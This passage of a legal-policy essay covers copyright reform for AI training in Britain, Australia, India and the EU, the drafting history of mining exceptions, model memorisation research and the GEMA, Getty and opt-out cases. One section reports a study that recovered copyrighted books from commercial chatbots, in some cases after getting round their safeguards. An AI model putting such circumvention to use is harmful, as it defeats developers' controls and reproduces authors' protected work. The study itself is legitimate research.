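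By 13 October, the chair of the Commons committee on culture and media was asking which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin.

#### A narrower exception

The idea most likely to return is an exception for particular purposes, the most popular alternative among respondents who suggested their own. It could let people copy works to build or use an analytical tool, for instance to search for new medicines or detect harmful content online. It would not let anyone copy songs for a model whose output competes with them. Parliament would thus enact the distinction between analysis and generation that Dornis and Stober tried to find in the EU directive.

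The government admits that it has not yet worked out the exception's boundaries. General-purpose models are hard to classify because they can both analyse and write. Officials expect that their training would fall outside the exception and would mostly stay in the United States. The main beneficiaries would be groups such as a British laboratory that takes a finished model and trains it further on research papers. The reform is modest, but it would remove an obstacle for such a laboratory, because Section 29A can cover some of its work now but not the development of a commercial drug.

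### Australia

Australian law has no mining exception and no general fair use defence. Its "fair dealing" exceptions cover listed purposes such as research and news reporting. The law firm Simpsons reports that the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, asked for views in August 2025 on adding mining to the list. On 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the change. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* quotes her as saying there were "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI".

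The refusal means that a developer who copies protected works in Australia normally needs permission. To make permission easier to get, the government asked a group of industry and creative representatives to examine a paid collective licence, as Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025) describes. Under such a scheme, a collecting society could license the works of many owners at once, so a developer would not have to trace each owner. If owners could not opt out, the scheme would come close to India's proposal.

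The matter was soon in dispute again. In July 2026, *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that AI companies, including Anthropic, were offering to invest billions of dollars in data centres in return for an exemption, and that the governing Labor Party was divided. Two days later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that no company would be allowed to train on Australian work without "the artist's control". In *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026), AdNews interpreted this as a pledge to stop companies using work without consent, compensation or credit.

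A government proposal then leaked under which creators might have to opt out. On 2 October VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026) reported a complaint by the media workers' union that ministers had met executives of OpenAI and Anthropic days after the leak. An opt-out gives artists some control, so the proposal does not flatly contradict what Albanese said, but it is hard to reconcile with consent. At the end of October the government was still weighing payments to creators against investment, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options*, which relays a report in the Guardian. The options then under discussion would let owners block training through digital protections on their files or websites.

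Britain and Australia have moved in opposite directions within a year. Britain's ministers dropped the opt-out they started with, while Australia's first refused any exception and are now considering one.

### India

India's proposal departs furthest from the laws of the 2010s. On 8 December 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which oversees copyright, published a working paper by a committee formed that April. The committee rejected both the free mining exception that developers wanted and the voluntary licensing that owners wanted. It proposed that developers be allowed to train on any work they have lawfully accessed, without the owner's permission, but be required to pay royalties. Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* calls this a mandatory blanket licence.

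The royalties would depend on a developer's revenue and would be owed only once it launches a commercial product, so a university that trains a model for study would pay nothing. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that they would also cover past training. A new central body, CRCAT, would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies, which would pay their members.

Suppose the rate were 1% and a company earned $500 million a year in India. Dividing the resulting $5 million equally among ten million works would give 50 cents per work, or $40 a year for the illustrator's eighty drawings. These numbers are invented, and a real scheme would probably weight some works more heavily than others. The total royalty is easy to calculate, but it is hard to measure how much one drawing contributed to a model. The scheme would therefore need a formula for dividing the money,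 and owners would keep arguing about it.

The title of Scaria's *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026) raises the objection that a charge based on what a company earns, and not on whose work it copied, is much like a tax. Obhan, in *India AI copyright paper*, criticizes the committee for relying on a major public interest in access to works without explaining why the public has such an interest in private companies' models. Owners would also lose the right to refuse, which is Rosati's complaint about paid exceptions in general. However, the proposal would pay writers and artists whom no developer will ever approach with a contract, and start-ups would not need lawyers to negotiate individual deals.

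The department took comments until 6 February 2026. In May, commentators were still discussing the scheme as a proposal. Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before anyone owed a royalty.

### The EU's review of its own text

In the EU, calls for new legislation come mostly from people who think Article 4 allows developers to do too much. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told its legal affairs committee in July 2025 that the Commission should urgently examine whether existing copyright law is adequate. According to the trade newsletter Complete Music Update, he wanted either to revisit Article 4 or to write a separate exception for AI.

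Parliament passed a resolution on the subject in March 2026, with Voss as rapporteur, the member who drafts the text. Parliament called for detailed disclosure of the protected works that developers use, fair payment for their owners, and EU copyright rules for every generative model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. It rejected letting companies train on everything for a flat fee, so it would not welcome a scheme like India's in its simplest form. The resolution is not binding. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and Parliament can do little more than press it to act.

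Article 30 of the 2019 directive requires the Commission to review the law, no earlier than 7 June 2026, and report its findings to Parliament and the member states' governments. In June the Commission was already gathering evidence for an impact assessment, the study that normally precedes a legislative proposal. If it proposes changes, Parliament and the governments must agree on a text, and if that text is a directive, each country must then write it into national law.

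Euroconsumers used this call for evidence to defend the existing exceptions. It also asked for standard opt-out formats and for payments to creators once a model earns money. These requests partly conflict. Euroconsumers would rather have owners who opt out paid later than have their works kept out of training, and an opt-out that leads only to payment is close to a statutory licence.

Italy's parliament has already legislated on the question. Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025 added an article to the country's copyright statute that permits mining "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI" under the existing exceptions. The Italian law cannot settle what the directive means, because those exceptions implement EU law. If the EU court held that Article 2(2) does not cover generative AI training, Italy would probably have to apply its article more narrowly.

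### Objections to a new vote, and replies

Opponents point out that legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the current directive in September 2016, the EU adopted it in April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to put it into national law. At a similar pace, a process begun in 2027 would end in late 2031. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, that the wait would do damage. Companies that plan several years of training would not know the rules, and those that built their procedures around the opt-out might see their investment lose value. Biga calls this a "regulatory shock".

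Supporters of new legislation reply that companies do not know the rules now. Like Company's complaint concerns events of 2023 and 2024, and the EU court may still decline to answer the questions about training. A new law can protect past investment with a transitional rule, which a judgment usually cannot do. Legislators can also move faster when they want to, as when negotiators added the copyright duties to the AI Act at the last stage.

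Biga also estimates what the EU would lose by replacing the opt-out with a licence for every work. An exception with no limits would bring €1.2 trillion of additional output by 2035, and keeping the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of it. The estimate assumes that compulsory licensing would substantially slow AI development. But Biga also warns that companies can easily move their training abroad. If they can, Europeans would presumably keep using the resulting models and still get much of the benefit. The gains at risk would then be those from hosting the training, which the British government found too uncertain to predict with confidence.

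Reopening a text also invites lobbying, and Australia is the clearest example. The government listened to companies that could offer data centres, and an option it had ruled out was back under discussion within a year. British developers made a similar case when they linked a permissive law to investment. Creators lobby too, and in Britain they did it more effectively, with the support of well-known musicians. Leaving the old law alone doesn't remove the influence of interested parties. Google funded a study of how to read the EU exceptions, and associations of authors and artists commissioned the one by Dornis and Stober. But ministers will always weigh jobs and investment, which a court need not do when it interprets "analytical technique". The objection therefore has some force, mainly in countries where one side has much more to offer the government than the other.

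Another problem is that a national parliament can regulate copying in its own country, but most large models come from the United States or China. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English court held that a model trained abroad can infringe copyright when somebody imports it into Britain, but only if it contains copies of the works. That ruling was under appeal when the British government reported in March 2026. British publishers wanted Parliament to go further and require every model on the British market to meet British copyright standards. The government declined for the time being because some providers might withdraw or delay their models, which would harm start-ups that build on them. The EU has a much larger market, so it has more room to impose such a rule. In Britain or Australia, a law requiring licences may protect copyright owners only against local developers.

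The last objection is that a definition written for today's models may become outdated, as the old one did. There are already signs of this. The British proposal of 2024 was mainly about training, and officials had to work out separately what it would mean for retrieval-augmented generation. They also conceded that they did not know how copyright would affect AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Singapore's ministry has also found its policy questions shifting from training to output. An "AI-specific" exception of the kind Voss suggested would depend even more on predicting correctly how AI will develop, because it would name the technology.

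Supporters of a new vote can accept all this and reply that a law's age matters less if someone has a duty to review it. The directive gives the Commission such a duty, and in Britain the Lords' amendments were defeated but led to one for ministers. Neither duty guarantees a new law. Britain's ministers met theirs on time and left the 2014 exception unchanged.

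## What the lawmakers knew about machine learning

Many people who want a new vote on generative training, and many who want courts to narrow the old exceptions, start from the claim that the legislators of the 2010s did not have such training in mind. This is easiest to check for the EU, whose Parliament publishes its drafts, minutes and debates. Žikovská (2025) examined these records in *Assessment of the Applicability of the TDM Exception*.

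### The search of the EU papers

Žikovská, a copyright scholar at Charles University in Prague, started with papers from well before the Commission's proposal. They came from two working groups, one on copyright reform and one on robotics and AI, that the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up in 2014 and 2015. She also read briefings by outside experts, reports on the committee's study trips to Beijing, Silicon Valley and Montpellier, amendments to the directive and records of plenary debates.

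She concludes that members of the Parliament could and should have known roughly what AI was, since their own committee held repeated hearings on it. They could also have known, before they voted, that mining and AI were connected. But by AI they meant programs that analyse large amounts of data, and in the early years mostly robots and self-driving cars. She therefore finds no basis for inferring that legislators wanted Article 4 to cover the training of systems that write or draw.

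Her main reason is that the public did not yet know of such systems. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, more than three years after the directive, and she thinks nobody can expect members of parliament to be experts on every subject they vote on. She accepts that some experts may have seen the connection.

The examples available to the Commission support her. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the EU Copyright Law's Blind Spots*, a blog post about her article, draws on a 2014 report by a Commission expert group. The experts described mining video for weather research and police work, mining data on shoppers' spending, and studying how EU documents use the word "digital". None of these uses produces a new text or picture.

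Still, some generative systems were publicly known before the directive passed. In October 2018, while negotiators were working on the directive, Christie's sold a portrait that a French art collective had made with a program trained on about 15,000 older portraits. It sold for $432,500, and newspapers around the world reported the sale. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a news story for several paragraphs. Negotiators had settled the directive's text the day before, and the Parliament voted on it almost six weeks later.

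In October 2016 a member of the European Parliament proposed amending a report on robots to say that robots and AI cannot be authors and that copyright should not protect what they produce. The report, from January 2017, called for criteria to decide when works produced by computers or robots count as an "own intellectual creation", the EU's test for copyright. So the committee that handled the copyright directive had already considered who would own works produced by programs. None of the papers Žikovská quotes connects that question with the works a developer would first have to copy to build such a program.

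Her sources come mainly from the Parliament's website, which is another limit, particularly for Article 4. Margoni and Kretschmer trace this general exception to a proposal by the Dutch delegation in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. If Dutch officials wrote down what they expected companies to do with the exception, the note may well be in files she didn't search.

### What people said about AI during the drafting

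In February 2018 Rosati, who now opposes the broad reading of the exceptions, briefed the legal affairs committee on the technical side of mining. She wrote that classical mining and machine learning have different uses, but that "both use the same key algorithms to discover patterns in data". This is compatible with her present view, since a developer can run a mining algorithm and then do something more with the result. But a committee member who read the briefing had reason to expect that an exception for mining would cover machine learning. A companion study by Christophe Geiger and two colleagues covered the legal side and, according to CREATe's *Study published on the legal aspects of Copyright Directive* (2018), recommended a mandatory exception that was not limited to research organisations.

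On 11 September 2018 Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member, told the plenary that clear mining rules had not been discussed much but were "crucial for the development of Europe's artificial intelligence industry". This is the plainest statement Žikovská quotes from the debates, but it is weak evidence of what the majority wanted, because CREATe lists Schaake's amendments as unsuccessful and the debate was mostly about how far online platforms should answer for what their users upload. The following week, members of the legal affairs committee visited start-ups in Montpellier, who told them about access to data for training AI.

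In June 2019, the Parliament's research service wrote that legislators had added Article 4 to contribute to "the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence". The note came out after the vote, so no member can have relied on it. But it is good evidence of how knowledgeable staff understood the article at the time, because it predates the arguments about chatbots.

Specialists did argue about mining. An earlier edition of the same European Parliament briefing, *Copyright in the digital single market*, lists the mining exception as one of the three main subjects of debate, along with the press publishers' right and the duties of platforms.

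### From a research exception to a general one

The Commission's proposal of 14 September 2016 would have allowed mining only by research organisations, for scientific research. In January 2015, a draft report for the legal affairs committee had already called for allowing mining "for all purposes" by anyone with permission to read a work. In December 2016, Dutch parliamentarians of the VVD, a liberal party, asked why the Commission had left out companies' research departments, where innovation often begins. In the Parliament, four members wanted the directive to mention start-ups and journalists, and another wanted it to cover anyone with lawful access.

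The Council then drafted a second, optional exception. The Parliament took up the idea in September 2018, and the negotiators made it Article 4. COMMUNIA's *Text and Data Mining* compares the Council's draft with the other versions.

| Version | Who could mine | Conditions | Did every country have to adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, September 2016 | Research organisations | Scientific research only | Yes |
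| Council, by June 2018 | Anyone, in addition to research bodies and heritage institutions | Only temporary copies; the owner has not reserved the use | No |
| Parliament, September 2018 | Anyone, in addition to research bodies | The owner has not reserved the use by machine-readable means | No |
| Final agreement, 13 February 2019 | Anyone, in addition to research bodies and heritage institutions | The owner has not reserved the use; miners may keep copies as long as mining requires | Yes |

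The mining provisions changed significantly after June 2018 for companies that build training datasets, although the Wolters Kluwer post holds that they did not. A developer works with the same files for months, so the earlier exception, which covered only temporary copies, would have been of little use to it. Because the exception was optional, the developer would also have had to find out which governments had adopted it.

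The people who widened the exception talked about businesses, start-ups and journalists. They wanted to allow commercial mining, and at least some of them wanted this to support AI. In return, copyright owners got the right to opt out, which suggests that negotiators expected some owners to object. Žikovská quotes nobody who discussed whether the miners' products might compete with the works they mined.

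### Japan and Singapore

Japan's government openly changed its copyright law for the sake of AI. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2019 commentary on the 2018 reform, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*, describes big data and AI as part of a "fourth industrial revolution" that the old exceptions were too specific to accommodate. Its list of things that companies can now do without permission begins with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The government had surveyed about 3,700 companies and considered a general clause like American fair use, but decided against it, partly because most Japanese companies preferred clear rules and disliked going to court.

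The drafters also made the provisions somewhat abstract so that they could accommodate new uses arising from future technology, as Akiyama, a former official of the agency, explained in *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程* (2019). Because Article 30-4 might cover uses that nobody could yet imagine, the drafters added a proviso against unreasonable harm. The old Article 47-7 had no such general proviso, because nobody then expected data analysis to harm copyright owners.

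The officials had even considered programs that make pictures. According to the commentary, someone may copy photographs of a place to build a computer animation of it, unless viewers can still perceive the photographs' creative features in the animation. The commentary, published three years before ChatGPT, also contains the rule about mixed purposes that the subcommittee applied to generative models in 2024. The officials' example is an electronics shop that plays films so that customers can compare television sets. The shop cannot rely on Article 30-4, because customers may also enjoy the films.

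Private lawyers had thought about generative models more directly. STORIA Law's commentary, written before the new article took effect, discusses a seller who offers one author's complete comics as training data for a model that generates characters in a certain style. The lawyer thought the proviso would rule out the sale because buyers could simply read the comics, but did not treat the model itself as a problem.

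Singapore's legislators had the most information about generative AI, because by 2021 people had been using GPT-3 to write essays for about a year. They explicitly included the training of programs in the exception, but the more specific examples in the statute and from the ministry were analytical uses, such as sentiment analysis and image recognition. The minister's remark that such analysis makes no use of a work's expressive nature is also hard to apply to a program that learns to write from novels.

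### The word "statistical"

One change in the wording of Japan's exception appears to show that lawmakers had modern machine learning in mind. The old Article 47-7 covered only "statistical" analysis (統計的な解析), but Article 30-4 drops that word and refers to "analysis" (解析), according to a side-by-side comparison by SOFTIC.

Readers of English can easily miss this because the government's translation of Article 30-4, as PAI Platform quotes it, still has "other statistical analysis". STORIA Law's own translation has "analysis such as comparison and classification". Only the Japanese text has legal force, and it does not contain the word "statistical".

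The agency says it deleted "statistical" because people could by then imagine many kinds of analysis, and that the exception therefore covers copying works into a database as training data for deep learning. SOFTIC's notes mention the "algebraic" and "geometric" analysis that deep learning involves. So the drafters dropped the word to cover deep learning, or at least they said so in October 2019, more than a year after the Diet passed the law. The deletion probably removed a doubt rather than legalising anything new. According to STORIA Law, a company could already copy works to train its own models under the old article, and one can reasonably describe adjusting a model's weights as statistics.

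Some of the people involved in Japan, Singapore and the EU expected the exceptions to help AI, and in Japan and Singapore this was official policy. The published papers do not show legislators in any of the three discussing a model that learns from novels and then writes new ones.

### Does it matter what they knew?

The answer depends on what a judge looks for in a statute. Some lawyers look for the lawmakers' actual intent, meaning what they wanted to achieve, as far as their papers and speeches show it. Others ask what purpose the text serves today, whatever the lawmakers had in mind. Žikovská studies actual intent and notes that its adherents disagree. Originalists ask what legislators intended when they passed the law, while counterfactualists ask how those legislators would have decided if they had known what people know now.

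The EU papers give originalists less support than Žikovská suggests. If no legislator thought about generative training, none intended either to allow or to forbid it. The legislators did intend something more general when they defined mining as "any automated analytical technique", since people who write "any" usually want to include techniques they cannot name. Suppose that in 2024 a laboratory had invented a new way to find possible drugs by analysing research papers. Hardly anyone would say that it falls outside the definition, even though no member of the Parliament foresaw it in 2019. To exclude generative training, a lawyer has to show that it differs from the drug search in a way that matters. The obvious difference is how people use the result, but an argument based on this difference concerns the purpose of the exception, and it would be just as strong if a few legislators had foreseen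 ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whose intent should count. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that the Parliament approved its negotiating position by 438 votes to 226, after a debate in which members disagreed mainly about press publishers and platforms. Many who voted for it probably had no opinion on mining.

Authors care more about what lawmakers would have done had they known about generative AI, but the evidence on this conflicts. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking for fair payment to the owners of works used in training, so informed lawmakers might well have made the exception conditional on payment. However, the negotiators of the AI Act knew about ChatGPT, and they built on the opt-out in Article 4 without adding a payment requirement.

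The EU court gives drafting history limited weight, as in its case on lending e-books. When the Commission proposed the lending rules, it wrote that it wanted to exclude electronic transmission. The court replied that the Commission had not clearly meant books and that the exclusion did not appear in the text of the rules. Since the court did not treat that written wish as binding, it is unlikely to infer an exclusion from drafting history that does not mention one.

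Žikovská writes that a statute's text should prevail where it conflicts with the lawmakers' will, because most people can read the statute but cannot research what the lawmakers wanted. She accepts that historical evidence counts for less as a law gets older. She considers it most useful for checking claims about a law's purpose, which lawyers can otherwise make up to suit their clients.

She also reports a scheme by the legal theorist Filip Melzer that defines the role of drafting history more exactly. Under it, a court normally follows clear wording but may depart from it if the wording runs counter to the provision's evident purpose. The court still follows the wording if the drafting history expressly supports it and society has not changed much since, or if the legal system forbids courts to narrow the provision. For Article 4, the drafting history does not expressly support including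 generative training, and a great deal has changed since 2019. So under Melzer's scheme, the history would not stop a court from narrowing the article to fit its purpose. The critics would still have to show that the purpose is evident, which is difficult because one recital mentions new knowledge and another mentions innovation in the private sector.

The lawmakers' intent matters less in Singapore, where a speech in Parliament cannot override clear wording. In Japan, a judge would reach much the same result by following either the lawmakers' actual intent or the law's present purpose. Officials meant Article 30-4 to cover deep learning as well as uses they could not foresee, so a judge who followed their intent would start by including generative training. The judge would also have to take the proviso seriously, because the drafters added it for unforeseen uses, and a tool that imitates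 one illustrator's style is a good candidate for such a use. That supports the minority on the subcommittee. But under the agency's test, whether the proviso applies depends on whether the use conflicts with the current or future market for the owner's work, and pictures that only share a style may belong to a different market.

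## Whether models keep copies, and whether opt-outs work

The legislators who thought mining harmless assumed that miners would keep their findings but not the works themselves. In the EU, they also assumed that owners could keep their works out of commercial mining by objecting. Researchers have since tested both assumptions on generative models. They know more about copies than about opt-outs, because anyone can examine a model whose weights are public, but only the developer knows which opt-outs its crawlers encountered and how they responded.

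### How much text a model keeps

A model has memorised a text when its weights encode that particular text as well as the general patterns of the language. The usual way to show this is extraction, getting the model to write the text out. If it produces a long and distinctive passage from its training data, the passage must be in the weights, since the model has nowhere else to store it. Failure to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because a better method might succeed.

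In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much 14 models had memorised of each of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. They cut each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, so the 270,870 characters of *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 stretches. For each stretch, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

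That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will complete the stretch about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰). Ordinary prose contains many words that nobody could predict with close to 90% confidence, so the product for an unfamiliar text is practically zero. Cooper and colleagues counted a stretch as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires about 87% per token on average.

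Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers used it to generate a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel.

This contradicts claims made by both sides in the American lawsuits. Llama memorised text from Harry Potter, so developers are wrong to say that its weights hold only statistical correlations. Authors often describe models as giant copying machines, but that isn't true of Llama and most of the other books. Earlier studies mostly reported averages over random samples of training text, but a court has to decide about one work at a time. This is a problem for authors who sue as a class, because the model may have memorised one member's novel and none of another's.

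*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, by the lawyer Wyczik, questions whether models can hold whole works. It cites an estimate that a language model stores about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with a billion weights could store about 450 megabytes, while its training data runs to hundreds of gigabytes or more. Such a model cannot store all its training data, but it has room for a whole novel. At one byte per character, 450 megabytes would hold about 1,600 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. By the same estimate, Llama 3.1 70B could store about 31 gigabytes, enough for more than 100,000 such books if it stored nothing else.

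Nobody fully understands why a model memorises one text and not another. Memorisation is more likely when a text is repeated in the training data and when the model is larger. Famous novels and song lyrics are on many websites, so they occur repeatedly in the training data, while a local newspaper's report on a council meeting may appear only once.

#### Chatbots with safeguards

The models that Cooper and colleagues tested only continue a text. Companies add safeguards to the chatbots they sell, including training to refuse certain requests and filters on the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, examined whether books could still be recovered from four such products in August and September 2025. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best runs gave these results:

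| Model | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text, though they extracted nearly all of two books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They warn against using the figures to rank the products, because they configured each one differently and did not try to extract as much as possible.

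GPT-4.1's low score is hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. Its weights may contain little of the book, or they may contain all of it while the refusal keeps the text from being extracted. The difference matters legally because, if the weights contain the novel, the developer has arguably reproduced it even if no user ever sees a page. The refusal then affects only whether the developer also infringes through the model's answers.

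All four products are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Developers can also reduce memorisation deliberately. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich did so with Apertus, released in September 2025, by leaving some tokens out of the loss calculation during training. The model gets no correction for those tokens, so it doesn't learn them from that text, and when it reproduces the passage it tends to make a mistake at the first gap. The Apertus team reported much less verbatim recall and no loss of performance on other tasks. If that holds for the largest models, developers will find it harder to argue that keeping copies was a necessary part of analysing the texts.

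### GEMA v OpenAI: the lyrics in the weights

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich became the first European court to rule on memorisation. GEMA, the German collecting society, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

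The judges inferred memorisation from the match between the training data and the model's answers. PwC's *LG München* explains that they thought the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Coincidence is unlikely even for the short fragments that Wyczik criticises the court for relying on, such as a chorus of 25 words. If a model that had never seen the song gave each correct word a probability as high as one half, it would write the chorus correctly only about once in 34 million attempts.

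The court then divided the developer's work into stages, which the law professor Förster (2026) sets out in a table. Converting the texts into tokens and preparing them for processing counts as mining, and the German exceptions allow it. Memorisation in the model is a reproduction that the mining exceptions do not cover. OpenAI is also liable for the infringing answers, although users asked for them.

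The dividing line exists because mining takes information out of a text, but when training data end up complete in the weights, the developer has taken the text as well. It did not matter to the court that nobody can point to where a lyric sits in the weights, since the model can reproduce it. The court's test is close to Dornis and Stober's distinction between facts and expression, but it is easier to apply, because a judge can look at what is left after training without deciding what kind of information the algorithm used.

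GEMA won an injunction and an order for disclosure, with the amount of damages to be decided later. It also won the right to publish parts of the judgment in the press, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The court rejected GEMA's claim that wrongly attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

Wyczik's main objection is that something should count as a copy only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. Otherwise, any statistical trace that could help reconstruct a work might infringe. The worry is reasonable, but it helps OpenAI little here because making simple requests to a chatbot is normal use.

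His other argument may matter more on appeal. The 2001 directive allows member states to exempt the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material", and Wyczik thinks this covers rare, unintended memorisation. The Munich judges declined to apply the exemption because they read it as requiring the larger material to be a work itself, which a set of weights is not. The phrase "other material" supports Wyczik's reading, and he points out that the French and German versions are equally broad. OpenAI would still have to persuade a court that the lyrics are incidental even though its product reproduces them on request.

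#### The appeal and the Advocate General

OpenAI appealed, and Förster listed the appeal as pending in April 2026. The Munich judges had not asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that they saw no need to ask because the mining exception so clearly did not apply, and that they said the EU court would clarify the matter in *Like Company v Google*.

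That now looks optimistic, because Szpunar discusses the trained model as part of the questions about training, which he advises the Court not to answer. If the Court follows his advice, the Munich appeal court will have to decide for itself or send the Court its own questions.

The same Munich judges have applied their reasoning to music, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno over six compositions. Suno is an American company whose product generates songs. Conventus Law reports that the judges applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use. They also held that memorisation in the model was a reproduction in Germany.

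That separate finding matters because most large models come from outside the EU. A European court must work out which country's law applies before judging the training run. If the weights contain the work, there is a copy in every country where somebody stores the model, and the court can forbid that copy without ruling on the training.

### Getty Images v Stability AI: a model that stores nothing

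A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial in June 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026). That left a claim of secondary infringement, which in Britain covers people who import or deal in an "article" that is an "infringing copy" of a work.

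The judge agreed with Getty that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an "article". But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they had never contained or stored a copy of the works in dispute.

The two courts answered different questions on different evidence. GEMA showed that ChatGPT recited particular lyrics. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have involved copying its photographs during training, but it did not try to prove that the weights contained them. The judge replied, in effect, that a model must itself be a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy, and that copying during training does not make it one. That reasoning does not protect a model that does hold a work.

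Image generators also seem to memorise less. Carlini and colleagues (2023) searched for memorised pictures among the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and found about a hundred. The owner of one of those pictures would have a better case than Getty, but this would not strengthen Getty's case for the rest of its archive. Getty has since obtained permission to appeal.

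American courts have not settled the point either. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect them to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley used to represent Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in some of the cases the article discusses. Both European judgments fit the prediction, because simple requests produced the lyrics and nobody had extracted Getty's photographs.

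Lemley and Cooper call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Oddly, a model could become a copy without any change to its weights if somebody found an easier way to extract the text. A company that had released the weights in good faith could not recall them.

#### Evidence that would show whether a model holds a work

For a single work, Cooper and colleagues' measurement is nearly what a court needs. An expert would run it on the disputed text and on a control, such as a book by the same author that came out after the training run. If the model predicts both equally well, it has learned the author's style, but if it predicts the disputed text far better, it has memorised that text. The expert needs the weights or the model's token probabilities, so with a commercial chatbot the judge would have to order the developer to provide access.

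The court would still have to choose a threshold, because scientific evidence cannot settle where it should be. One model that Cooper and colleagues tested had a 35% chance of completing a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user would need about three attempts. At 0.1%, the researchers' cut-off, a user would need about a thousand, and a judge could sensibly treat the text as inaccessible in practice. But Cooper and colleagues report that in more recent work they often recovered nearly identical versions of such passages in a single attempt.

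Wyczik also wants courts to consider repeatability, the length of the passages and the economic harm. Repeatability and length help to show whether a copy exists, but economic harm does not. In EU law, harm belongs to the three-step test.

A developer relying on Article 4 can test a model for retained copies only once it is finished, and only against a list of well-known works, not the whole web.

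### How an owner opts out

Owners have three places to put an opt-out.

The most common opt-out is robots.txt, a small text file at a fixed address on a website. It lists crawlers by name, with the parts of the site each should avoid. A crawler that ignores the file still gets the page. An owner also has to know the crawlers' names. For example, an owner who wants a site to appear in Google's search results but not in its training data allows Google's ordinary crawler and refuses "Google-Extended", a name Google created for this purpose. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar expressly accepts refusing Google-Extended as a way to opt out.

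Metadata are notes in the header of a web page or inside a file, such as a photograph's record of who took it. They travel with the file, so a photographer's reservation can survive when someone reposts the picture, but many platforms delete them on upload.

Terms of use are sentences written for people. Whether they count as machine-readable is the point on which European courts have disagreed:

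- In October 2025, Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a ban on data mining that the housing site BoligPortal had placed in an ordinary web page, linked from the foot of its site. Wolters Kluwer notes that the site did not need a robots.txt entry as well.
- In December 2025, the Hamburg appeal court rejected the photo agency's terms in the LAION case. It judged them by the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and found no proof that software could have understood them then.

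These rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because Szpunar's test is whether current crawlers can reliably interpret the terms. The same wording can therefore fail as an opt-out in 2021 and succeed in 2026. A company that advertises a model able to summarise contracts will struggle to argue that its crawler cannot interpret "no data mining". Cost is not much of an excuse either. At ten cents per million tokens, having a model read 5,000 tokens of terms on each of 50 million websites would cost $25,000. Terms that contradict the same site's robots.txt are a harder problem, since a program can read both and still be unable to determine which the owner meant.

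An owner who does not opt out permits copying for training, provided access was lawful. But Rijo reports that Szpunar rejects Google's argument that leaving an article freely accessible implies consent for a chatbot to fetch it to answer questions.

### What an opt-out does not reach

A reservation on a website applies to future visits to that website. C4, a dataset that many developers have used, comes from an April 2019 web crawl, before the EU published its directive. If a newspaper edited its robots.txt in 2024, the change did not affect the copies of its articles already in C4. The directive does not specify what happens to copies a miner already holds when the owner objects.

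A developer can choose to honour objections made after a page was crawled. The Apertus team applied the robots.txt files of early 2025 to older crawls as well, and removed the pages those files blocked. This works only before training, because a developer cannot simply delete what a model has learned from a page. After that, the reliable remedy is to train again without the page.

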